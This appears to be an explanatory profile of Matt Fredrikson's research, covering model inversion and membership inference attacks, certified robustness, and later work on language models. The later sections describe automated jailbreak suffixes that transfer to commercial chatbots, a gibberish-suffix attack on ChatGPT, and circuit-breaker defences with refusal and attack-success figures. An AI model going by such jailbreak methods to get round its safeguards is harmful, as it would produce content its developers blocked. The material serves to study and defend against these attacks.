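# Matt Fredrikson's career, from privacy research at Wisconsin to Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI

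## Doctoral research at Wisconsin on what trained models reveal about people

Matt Fredrikson is a computer scientist who studies how attackers exploit machine learning systems and how to defend against them. He is an associate professor in the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive and co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems. He did his doctoral research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He was still a doctoral candidate there in February 2015, when he gave the talk *Inference Attacks* at Princeton, and by the end of that year he was publishing from Carnegie Mellon.

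Much of Fredrikson's Wisconsin work concerns inference attacks, in which an outsider tries to learn a private fact about a person from information that looks harmless, such as a social network update, a published research article or the answers of a web service. Somesh Jha, a professor of computer sciences at Wisconsin, co-wrote most of the papers below. Thomas Ristenpart, a security researcher who was then an assistant professor in the same department, collaborated on the machine learning work and moved to Cornell Tech in 2015.

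### Early work on proving software safe

Fredrikson's early papers were about software. In 2010 he, Jha and others published *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors*, which describes a method that compares what malicious and ordinary programs do and derives a description that fits only the malicious ones. In 2011 he worked with Microsoft researchers on *Verified Security for Browser Extensions*. Browser extensions can often read every page a user opens. In their system, a developer wrote a policy listing the data an extension could access, and a checker then used formal verification to prove mathematically that the code followed the policy.

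In 2014 Fredrikson and Jha applied the same approach to privacy, using a technique they named satisfiability modulo counting. An ordinary logic solver decides whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. Their extension also handles conditions on how many values do, which is a natural measure of secrecy. Suppose a program holds a salary, a whole number of thousands between 1 and 100, and publishes only whether it exceeds 50. Either answer leaves 50 possible salaries. If the program also publishes whether the salary exceeds 52, an observer can narrow a salary of 51 or 52 down to those two figures. A developer might require every possible output to leave at least ten candidates. Fredrikson described a tool that either finds a violation of such a requirement or proves that there is none.

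Counting the remaining candidates has a weakness, since ten candidates protect nobody if one is far more probable than the other nine. In an attack published the same year, Fredrikson and his colleagues weighed the candidates by probability.

### The warfarin study

A trained model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. In the simplest kind, linear regression, the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and training consists of finding the weights. The trained model can make predictions without the original records, so medical researchers often publish a model while keeping the patients' data private. "Machine learning sorts through the training dataset and distills it," Fredrikson told the university's Wisconsin Institute for Discovery in its article *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*. He wanted to know whether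 the model still revealed private information about the patients.

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied the question using warfarin dosing. Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, too much causes bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between two people. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54 percent of the variation in dose. An international consortium had gathered records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from genotype, demographics and medical history. The Wisconsin group rebuilt that model on 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for testing. The records were public in de-identified form, and the group used them to stand in for the many similar datasets that hospitals cannot release.

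The attacker in the study has the model and wants one patient's genotype. He knows the patient's stable dose of warfarin, and either some basic demographics (age group, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the two genes. He also knows how common each attribute value is in the data and how large the model's errors tend to be, figures that researchers commonly publish alongside a model. He then runs the model backwards, a procedure the authors named model inversion:

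1. He lists every complete patient record that agrees with what he already knows.
2. He feeds each one through the model and notes the predicted dose.
3. He scores each record by multiplying the frequencies of its attribute values by the fit, which is the probability that a patient with that predicted dose would really be on the known dose.
4. He adds up the scores of all records that share a genotype and picks the genotype with the highest total.

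The total for genotype *g* is the sum of π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) · ∏ *p*(*x*ᵢ) over all candidate records *x* containing *g*. Here *y* is the known dose, *f*(*x*) is the predicted dose, π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is the fit between the two doses, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the frequency of each attribute value.

In an invented example, 60 percent of patients have the first of two genotypes and 40 percent have the second. The attacker's target takes a low dose. The model predicts a high dose for the first genotype, a poor fit of 0.1, and a dose near the true one for the second, a fit of 0.3. Multiplying each genotype's frequency by its fit gives scores of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The attacker picks the second genotype, although it is rarer, and gives it a probability of 0.12 / (0.06 + 0.12), or two thirds.

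Fredrikson and colleagues proved that no other rule makes fewer errors on average for an attacker with this information, provided the attacker treats the attributes as independent of one another. Real attributes are not independent, and the researchers acknowledged that the method can do badly where the individual frequencies are a poor guide to how attributes occur together. They therefore had to test its actual performance by experiment.

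The study demonstrated a privacy risk for only one of the two genes, VKORC1. That gene comes in three combinations, and an attacker who always guessed the most common one would be right 36 percent of the time. Model inversion was right in up to 58 percent of cases, only about five percentage points below a regression that the authors had trained on the patients' data specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither model inversion nor a regression trained to predict the gene was more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which 75 percent of patients have.

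The group then tested the standard defence. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006, is a guarantee that one person's record can change a published result only slightly, and programmers achieve it by adding random noise. Formally, a randomized procedure *K* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in a single row and any set *S* of possible outputs,

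Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 1, one person's record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, and at ε = 20 it is nearly 500 million, so the guarantee means almost nothing. The researchers tested two existing methods, one that adds noise while fitting the regression and one that produces a noisy copy of the dataset. With the noisy regression at ε = 1, the attacker's advantage on VKORC1 fell from 22 points to about 5. At ε = 20 the noise gave almost no protection. The noisy datasets leaked more than the noisy regressions at the same ε.

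The study estimated how the accuracy lost to differential privacy would affect patients, whereas most evaluations at the time only measured the loss. In simulated 90-day clinical trials, each virtual patient, drawn from the 853 held-back records, was tested with three starting doses: the usual fixed 10 milligrams a day, one based on the ordinary genetic model, and one based on a differentially private model. A physiological model predicted how the patient's blood would respond, simulated clinic visits adjusted the dose, and published risk figures were used to convert the clotting measurements into probabilities of stroke, bleeding and death. With ε at 5 or below, private dosing was generally worse than the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data and so leaks none. The risk of death or other harm rose by a factor of up to 1.26. Private models began to improve on the fixed dose only at ε = 20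 and above, far outside the range that protected the genotype.

"We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson told WID. Ristenpart added that clinics were not yet using such models, so the public had no cause for alarm. The researchers acknowledged that their finding covered only two noise-adding methods of 2014 and that better ones might succeed. They also noted that randomized trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improves warfarin dosing in real patients, so the benefit that seemed to be lost to privacy was uncertain. They suggested restricting access to the model where privacy and usefulness truly conflict. Eric Lantz, the paper's second author, met the same obstacle with another learning technique. In *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records* (2016), he called differential privacy promising for clinical data but concluded that "present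 methods seriously limit utility."

Fredrikson and his colleagues won a best paper award for the study at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main conferences in computer security. Fredrikson also held a Microsoft Research graduate fellowship. His biography for a later talk, *Alignment and Control with Representation Engineering*, lists a 2024 USENIX Test of Time Award but not the paper that won it. The warfarin study, published ten years earlier, is the most likely winner.

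### Faces from confidence scores

The warfarin attack tries every possible value of the missing attribute. That is easy with three genotypes but infeasible with a photograph, which has thousands of pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got around this problem by using confidence scores, which many commercial services revealed. A classifier usually returns such a score with its answer, for instance a probability of 0.83 that a picture shows a certain person.

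An attacker who knows a person's name and has access to a face recognition model can use the model's confidence score to try to reconstruct that person's face. He starts from a blank image, calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the model's confidence that the image shows that person, makes the changes and repeats until a blurred face appears. To test whether the reconstructions were recognizable, Fredrikson and his coauthors hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five photographs and had to pick out the person or answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest of the three models tested, the most skilled workers chose correctly about 95 percent of the time.

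Reconstructions from the more complex models were worse. Jia later wrote in *The Secret Revealer* that attempts to invert neural networks, even simple ones, had until then "failed to produce convincing results", and offered a method that could invert deep networks. The 2015 result is best read as proof that the danger exists for small models with one category per person. The attack recovers a typical image of a category, so it can reveal someone's face if the category contains only that person, whereas a category such as "dog" yields a generic dog.

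The paper's other target was the decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of simple questions. The authors trained trees on lifestyle surveys and tried to infer whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. In the stronger version of this attack, the attacker also sees how many training respondents followed each path through the tree.

These defences reduced the models' usefulness far less than those in the warfarin study. If a face recognition service rounds its confidence scores, small changes to the pixels no longer move the score, so the attacker can't tell which changes to make. For decision trees, the researchers changed a standard training algorithm to control how early a tree uses the sensitive attribute. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that model owners could avoid these attacks "with negligible degradation to utility." Both defences stopped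 the attacks in the paper, but neither comes with a proof, so they give weaker assurance than differential privacy against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### McSherry's objection

In June 2016 Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, published a blog post ironically titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on differential privacy, places it directly below the warfarin paper, as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. McSherry argued that such attacks show a model doing what science is supposed to do. Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016) report in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* that he distinguished private information from personal information. Private information consists of "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data", while personal information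 also includes facts that others can infer about you from data you never contributed to.

The privacy researcher Vitaly Shmatikov uses a standard illustration in his lecture slides. Suppose people know that you smoke, and a study then finds that smoking and cancer go together. They have learned something about you, and they would have learned it even if you hadn't taken part in the study. Similarly, the link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose is a fact of human biology. Anyone who knows it can guess a patient's genotype from the dose, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. In *Privacy in the Year 2027*, Shmatikov applied the objection to the warfarin study and proposed measuring a breach of privacy as the gap between what a model lets an attacker infer about a member of the training set and what it lets the attacker infer about anyone else.

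In the warfarin paper, the attack was three percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for those held back. Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison over a hundred splits of the data and found that the gap was very unlikely to be chance, so the model leaked something about the people it was trained on. But the attack's full gain over guessing was up to 22 points. By Shmatikov's test, about three of those points were a leak and roughly 19 were inference about the population.

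The objection also changes the meaning of the clinical result. Differential privacy is meant to hide the effect of any one record, which here means closing the three-point gap. At ε = 1 it closed that gap, but it also removed most of the attacker's other 19 points, probably because the noise damaged the link between gene and dose that doctors need to choose the dose. If so, much of the conflict between privacy and patient safety came from using differential privacy for protection it does not offer. Fredrikson and his coauthors knew of the mismatch. They wrote that the technique "does not explicitly aim to protect attribute privacy," and defended the test by noting that others had proposed it for that purpose.

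Still, a patient whose insurer correctly guesses their genotype gains nothing from learning that the guess rested on other people's records. Acs and colleagues agree with McSherry on the definition but concede that inferences about groups can do harm, so they want an ethics committee to review data releases. They also turned his distinction into a procedure that predicts a person's sensitive attribute from the released data, deletes that person's record, repeats the anonymization and the prediction, and compares the results. If the two predictions barely differ, the inference came from the group.

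Xi Wu, Fredrikson, Jha and the database researcher Jeffrey Naughton published *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* the same year. They described the attack as a game, as cryptographers do, in which an attacker sees a model's output and some of its inputs and tries to guess a hidden one. For models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they related the attacker's chance of success to the hidden input's influence, meaning the probability that flipping it flips the output. This defined "model inversion" precisely, which the first two papers had not done. It only partly answers McSherry. Influence is a property of the model's formula and is the same for a patient in the training data as for a stranger, so the theory measures how well an attacker can infer a hidden input but leaves open whether the result counts as a breach. Fredrikson and Jha addressed the training records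 directly in a later paper with other colleagues, *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), which links the risk to overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its own training examples better than new ones.

Later evidence has mostly favoured McSherry. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared such attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in missing values. Attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything they could not have worked out from the same knowledge of the population without it. Attackers who could inspect the model's internals did identify some sensitive records that imputation missed. Domingo-Ferrer is more sceptical still in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). He argues that an attacker can be certain a person is in the training data only if those data cover the whole population, and can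 then be certain of a sensitive value only if everyone who matches the person's known attributes shares it. The warfarin data meet neither condition. But an insurer who sets prices for thousands of customers could profit without certainty, from guesses that are right 58 percent of the time. Domingo-Ferrer also accepts that attackers have reconstructed training data from some models, and gives face recognition as one of two examples.

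## Carnegie Mellon and the move from privacy to provable robustness

Fredrikson works in two departments at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the Computer Science Department and the Software and Societal Systems Department. CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute, lists him among its core faculty. He wrote several of the papers below with doctoral students, working with Klas Leino and Zifan Wang on robustness and with Emily Black on fairness. He also helped Lujo Bauer, another CyLab professor, lead a project on machine learning in safety-critical systems. According to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #16*, a notice from a security research network, the project aimed to understand how attackers can spoof classifiers, including in ways that a person would not notice.

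At Wisconsin, Fredrikson had mostly studied what private information a model's answers reveal. After moving to Carnegie Mellon, he increasingly studied how easily someone can change those answers, and whether it is possible to prove that a small change to the input will not affect them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model produce the wrong output. The calculation resembles the one used in the model inversion attack on faces, except that the attacker starts from a real picture and adjusts its pixels until the model misclassifies it.

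Fredrikson was working on attacks that make neural networks misclassify their inputs before he had finished publishing on model inversion. He and Jha wrote an early study, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), with Papernot, McDaniel and two others, and it appeared at a European security conference in 2016. Their method calculates how each pixel affects the score of every class, then repeatedly changes the pixels that do most to raise the score of the attacker's chosen class and lower the others. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack produced the wrong digit the attacker had chosen 97 percent of the time. It changed about 4 percent of the pixels on average, or some 32 out of 784, and people still read the digits correctly.

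### Overfitting and membership inference

Meanwhile, Fredrikson continued his privacy research. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Samuel Yeom, Irene Giacomelli, Fredrikson and Jha examined why models leak information about their training records. One attack they analysed was membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. That fact can be sensitive in itself, for instance if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease.

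The paper describes the attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population, and he must say which it is. His advantage is the probability that he answers "member" when the record is a member, minus the probability that he answers "member" when it is not. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. Because the measure compares members with non-members from the same population, it leaves out whatever the model teaches about the population as a whole, which answers McSherry's objection.

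A very simple attack shows the connection with overfitting. The attacker looks up the model's error on the record, divides it by *B*, the largest error possible, and answers "not a member" with that probability. If the average error is *L*(train) on the training data and *L*(test) on new data, then

advantage = (1 − *L*(train)/*B*) − (1 − *L*(test)/*B*) = (*L*(test) − *L*(train)) / *B*.

The difference between test and training error is the usual measure of overfitting. Suppose a model makes no errors on its training data, has an average error of 0.2 on new data, and *B* is 1. The attacker then answers "member" for every member and for 80 percent of non-members, so his advantage is 0.2. If members and non-members are equally common, he is right 60 percent of the time.

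Overfitting is therefore enough to cause a leak, because this attack exploits any gap between training and test error, and a cleverer attack may do better. But a model can also leak without overfitting, so a small gap doesn't prove that it protects privacy. Average error is only one thing an attacker can observe, and a model can have the same average error on two groups of records while treating them differently in other ways. Yeom and his coauthors gave an extreme case, in which a dishonest training program plants secret signals for each training record at inputs that never occur in ordinary data. The model performs as well on new data as on old, but an accomplice who knows where to look can identify which records were used in training.

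In *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021), Black and Fredrikson studied how often a model's decision about one person changes when someone else's record enters or leaves the training data. For example, a bank's model might approve an applicant's loan only because a stranger's record was in the training data. They found such reversals in deep networks even where overfitting was small, and considered them unfair because a decision should not depend on chance in data collection. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) measures how imposing a fairness rule affects individuals, and describes Black and Fredrikson's question as a different one, about model stability. Differential privacy would also limit such reversals, since it bounds the effect of any single record.

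### Globally robust networks

Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and attackers broke most of them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a single paper. Certified robustness is an attempt to end this cycle by proving that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's answer. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson presented an image classifier that attempts this proof for each image and returns "not certified" when the proof fails.

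For the proof, Leino and colleagues measured the size of a change to a picture by squaring the difference in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A common limit is 36/255, or about 0.14, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could move one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, moving each by less than one step.

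A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the class that scores highest. To overturn the answer, the attacker must lift some rival's score above the winner's. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast he can do so. For a function *f*, it is the smallest number *K* such that, for any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂,

|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ *K* · ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

*K* is the function's steepest slope, and the function here is the difference between two classes' scores. If *K* is 10 and the attacker may change the picture by 0.14, he can shift the difference by at most 10 × 0.14 = 1.4. Suppose the top class scores 5.0 and the runner-up 3.2. The margin of 1.8 is more than 1.4, so no permitted change can put the runner-up ahead. If the same holds for every other class, the answer is certified.

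To run this test, the network computes one additional score. It takes each rival's score, adds the most that the rival could gain on the winner, and keeps the highest total. In the example, that total is 3.2 + 1.4 = 4.6, which is below the winner's 5.0, so the network returns its usual answer. If the margin had been only 1.2, the additional score would have been the highest and the network would have returned "not certified". That result means the test could not rule out an attack, though there may not be one.

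Leino and colleagues also described a simpler version, which bounds each score separately and assumes that the winning score falls and the rival score rises at their maximum rates. If each score had a constant of 8, the possible shift would be (8 + 8) × 0.14 = 2.24, and the same picture would not be certified. The two scores often rise and fall together, so a bound on their difference certifies more pictures.

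Finding the constant is the hard part. A network is a chain of layers, so multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives an upper bound. For example, two layers with limits of 3 and 4 give a bound of 12. This bound is usually too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. For networks trained in the ordinary way, the bound is too large to certify any robustness.

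Leino and colleagues solved this through training. They treated "not certified" as an extra class that is never the correct answer, so training penalized the network for every picture it got wrong or could not certify. The network could reduce the penalty only by widening its margins or flattening its slopes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound fell to 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of an ordinary network. The true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was fairly tight.

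A theorem in the paper shows that if some classifier can certify a finite set of pictures by using a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each, another classifier exists that gives the same answers and certifies them all with one constant. Some researchers had expected a single constant for all pictures to be too crude, since a function may be steep in places that no real picture comes near. The second classifier can exist because certified pictures with different answers must lie more than twice the permitted change apart. This leaves room for a border between them, and the score can rise evenly with distance from it. The theorem does not show whether training will find such a classifier. But a single constant has a large practical benefit, because the owner computes it once, before the model goes into use, and each later proof takes almost no computation.

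On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.14, the new network classified 77.0 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 85.7 percent for an ordinary network. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures it both classified correctly and certified, was 58.4 percent. The best earlier method with an equally firm guarantee reached 51.3 percent, and the ordinary network could certify none. When the researchers attacked the new network, it still classified 69.2 percent correctly, so about one picture in nine withstood the attack but could not be certified.

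Randomized smoothing, a competing technique that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, did better on accuracy, certifying 64.2 percent. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of each picture and takes a vote. Its certificates hold only with high probability, and researchers typically accept about one false certificate in a thousand. Smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the test set, while Leino's network took under half a second, a difference that matters if a system has to check each input as it arrives.

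A proof about a network also depends on the correctness of the program that computes it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the 2021 method for computing Lipschitz bounds does not guarantee soundness. The routine for measuring how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the constant is too small and the certificate may be false. Leino and colleagues had recognized that this could happen during training and ran the routine to convergence afterwards, but the result is still an approximation. The 2025 paper presents a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which computes bounds that are guaranteed to be high enough. Fredrikson had applied the same sort of formal verification to browser extensions in 2011.

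### LipNeXt

Certified networks stayed small for years, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) traced much of the difficulty to orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without stretching it. If every layer uses one, each layer's constant is exactly 1, and the product of these constants no longer overstates the network's true constant by much. But an ordinary training step changes the matrix's entries so that it is no longer orthogonal, and earlier methods needed heavy computation at every step to correct this.

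LipNeXt's training procedure keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation, instead of adding a correction to its entries. The exact formula for that rotation, a matrix exponential, is expensive. But the steps are tiny in large models, so the first few terms of its series are close enough:

exp(*A*) ≈ *I* + *A* + *A*²/2.

Here *A* describes the small rotation and *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the procedure replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

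A network for images must also combine information from neighbouring positions. Most use convolution, which takes weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which amounts to shifting the image. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifting some of the channels by one position.

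These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On CIFAR-10, at the same limit of 0.14, certified accuracy reached 73.2 percent, compared with 58.4 percent in 2021. With synthetic pictures added to the training data, certified accuracy was 81.7 percent and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 92.7 percent.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is much harder. On it, LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at the limit of 0.14 and 22.4 percent at a limit of 1. An earlier network that Fredrikson had built with Kai Hu, Andy Zou and others reached 14.2 percent at the larger limit. The reported lead at the smaller limit is 3 percentage points, but the same comparison includes a rival network, BRONet, that reached 40.7 percent with less than a twentieth of the parameters. BRONet, however, was trained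 with the help of synthetic pictures, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

In a test on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide still raised certified accuracy at the larger limit from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Increasing the number of layers from 64 to 128 did not improve it.

### What the proofs cover

Fredrikson and his collaborators questioned the value of this research themselves. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) acknowledged that companies deploy models that are open to adversarial examples and that few have adopted certified defences. The ℓp in the title stands for a family of distance measures that includes the one above. The paper defended certification as a minimum, arguing that a model is not fit for security-critical work if a change too small to see can fool it, whatever else it can withstand.

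A certificate means that the model would have given the same answer to the original picture, provided the attacker stayed within the limit, though that answer may still be wrong. Mangal and colleagues proved that no attacker who stays within the limit can push a model's accuracy below its certified accuracy, as long as the pictures in use resemble the test pictures and pictures of different classes lie at least twice the limit apart.

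Real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially patterned glasses, and have put patches on a stop sign to make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Even the digit attack in a 2015 paper that Fredrikson co-wrote exceeds the limit. Turning 32 pixels from black to white is a change of about 5.7, while the largest limit that Leino and colleagues used for digits was 1.58.

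Mangal and colleagues replied that some larger changes fit the same mathematics. A rotated picture is far from the original pixel by pixel, but researchers can describe the rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles. Mangal and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a general rule for when two pictures mean the same thing. A second model could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models. This is a good explanation of why researchers certify small distances, but a less persuasive reason for a company to give up accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argued that, in theory, a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify. But LipNeXt classified only 57.0 percent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly at the smaller limit, while ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 80 percent.

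The method fits language models badly, first because robustness is hard to define for them. A classifier picks one category from a fixed list, so it is clear when its answer has stayed the same, but a language model returns text, and many different replies to a question can be equally good. Mangal and colleagues confined their argument to classifiers partly because the meaning of robustness for other kinds of output depends on the application.

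Distance between texts is also a problem, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. An attacker who wants a chatbot to break its rules can also add as much text as the system accepts. Mangal and colleagues reproduced one such attack on ChatGPT, in which adding a string of gibberish after a harmful request led the model to comply. They noted that such strings do not fit directly within a small distance of the original text.

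Another obstacle is that language models rely on attention, a mechanism that lets each word's representation draw on those of other words. Hu and colleagues wrote that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control." They left it out of LipNeXt, though they borrowed other design ideas from attention-based networks.

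## Research on the robustness of language models since 2023

Since 2023, much of Fredrikson's research has been on language models, largely with Zico Kolter and Andy Zou. Kolter, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, helped develop randomized smoothing, the main alternative to Fredrikson's certified networks. Kolter and Fredrikson jointly advise Zou, a doctoral student in computer science, according to *Andy Zou*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

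A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically, and that some found on openly available models also worked on commercial ones. Fredrikson and Kolter were among the authors, as were Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind. Before publishing, the group shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

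The paper's introduction helps explain why Fredrikson's work then changed direction. He and his co-authors observed that almost nobody used the best defences against adversarial examples in practice. One of the three defences they cited was the certified network that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published two years earlier. Such defences needed too much computation, made models less accurate and usually stopped only a narrowly defined kind of attack. The researchers thought the same might happen with language models, so they called for "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to repairing models that can already produce harmful content. Fredrikson and his colleagues then looked for an alternative inside the model.

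### Representation engineering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, for every word or piece of a word. Many researchers study these numbers from the bottom up, tracing how individual neurons connect into circuits that perform a task. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued that this approach takes a great deal of manual work and has had trouble explaining complex behaviour. They proposed starting from the whole pattern of numbers and looking for the part that changes with a concept such as honesty.

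To find that part, the researchers give the model many pairs of prompts that differ in the concept. For honesty, one prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest. They record the representations at a given layer, subtract one from the other in each pair, and find the main direction of the differences.

They can then read the concept by measuring how far a new representation points along the direction, or control it by adding a multiple of the direction to the representation while the model is running. Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the honesty direction is (0.8, 0.6). A representation of (2, 1) has an honesty score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Adding twice the direction changes the representation to (3.6, 2.2) and raises the score to 4.2. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

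The control step also tests whether a direction merely accompanies honest answers or helps cause them. If answers become more honest when researchers add the direction, it has some causal role. Zou and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without using any labelled answers. They also extracted directions for harmfulness, emotion and the pursuit of power, and noted that this kind of control could make a model harder to jailbreak.

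### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains a model to change its representations only when its output is turning harmful. This is more involved than shifting a representation along one fixed direction. The method is named after the electrical device that cuts the current when a circuit overloads. Fredrikson and Zou did this work at Gray Swan AI, with Kolter as an adviser.

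The method needs two sets of examples. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The researchers removed any that closely resembled the requests in their later tests. The second, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For a model that already refuses well, the researchers also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set and deleted the request from some harmful examples, keeping only the answer. The request would otherwise lead the model toward refusal, and it would never form the representations they wanted to disrupt.

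During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same examples as the model in training. Let *r* be the frozen copy's representation of a piece of text and *r*′ the new model's. On harmful examples, training reduces the quantity

max(0, cos(*r*, *r*′)), where cos(*r*, *r*′) = (*r* · *r*′) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*r*′‖).

This cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If *r* is (3, 4) and training has moved *r*′ to (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, so training keeps pushing *r*′ away from *r*. At (4, −3) the similarity is 0 and the pushing stops. The cut-off is zero because a new representation at right angles to the one that led to harmful text has nothing in common with it, so there is no need to push it towards the opposite direction.

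On ordinary examples, training reduces ‖*r* − *r*′‖, the straight-line distance between the two representations, which holds the new model close to the old one. The total that training reduces at step *t* of *T* is

α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · (harmful term) + α(*t*/2*T*) · (ordinary term),

where α is a constant. For one of the models, α was 10 and *T* was 150. The harmful term therefore began with a weight of almost 10 and the ordinary term with almost none. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both were 5. The schedule breaks the harmful representations first and then gives more and more weight to preserving everything else. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

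When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its later layers receive representations they can't use, and the text tends to break down into nonsense. Refusal training, by contrast, teaches the model to refuse but leaves it able to write the harmful answer if someone gets past the refusal. Adversarial training uses examples of particular attacks to teach the model to resist them, so it may fail against a new one. Zou and colleagues reasoned that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways but the harmful answers they want vary much less, so a defence that acts on the answer shouldn't need to be designed for a particular attack.

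They tested the method on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The average in the table below covers plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the researchers had used in training. MT-Bench is a score out of ten for the quality of ordinary conversation. The last column gives the share of 500 harmless messages from real users that the model refused.

| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless messages refused |
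|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The comparison with adversarial training supports the reasoning. The adversarially trained model did slightly better than circuit breakers against the one attack it was trained on, and much worse against most of the others. The authors reported "almost no penalty" to ordinary performance, which is fair for the benchmarks, where scores fell by less than one percent. But the Llama model refused nearly three times as many harmless messages as before, though still far fewer than the 20.6 percent refused by Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time.

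The protection also depended on which harms the training examples covered. When the researchers trained the model on a single category of harm, it resisted requests in that category well but requests in distant categories less well. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, generalized worst to other categories.

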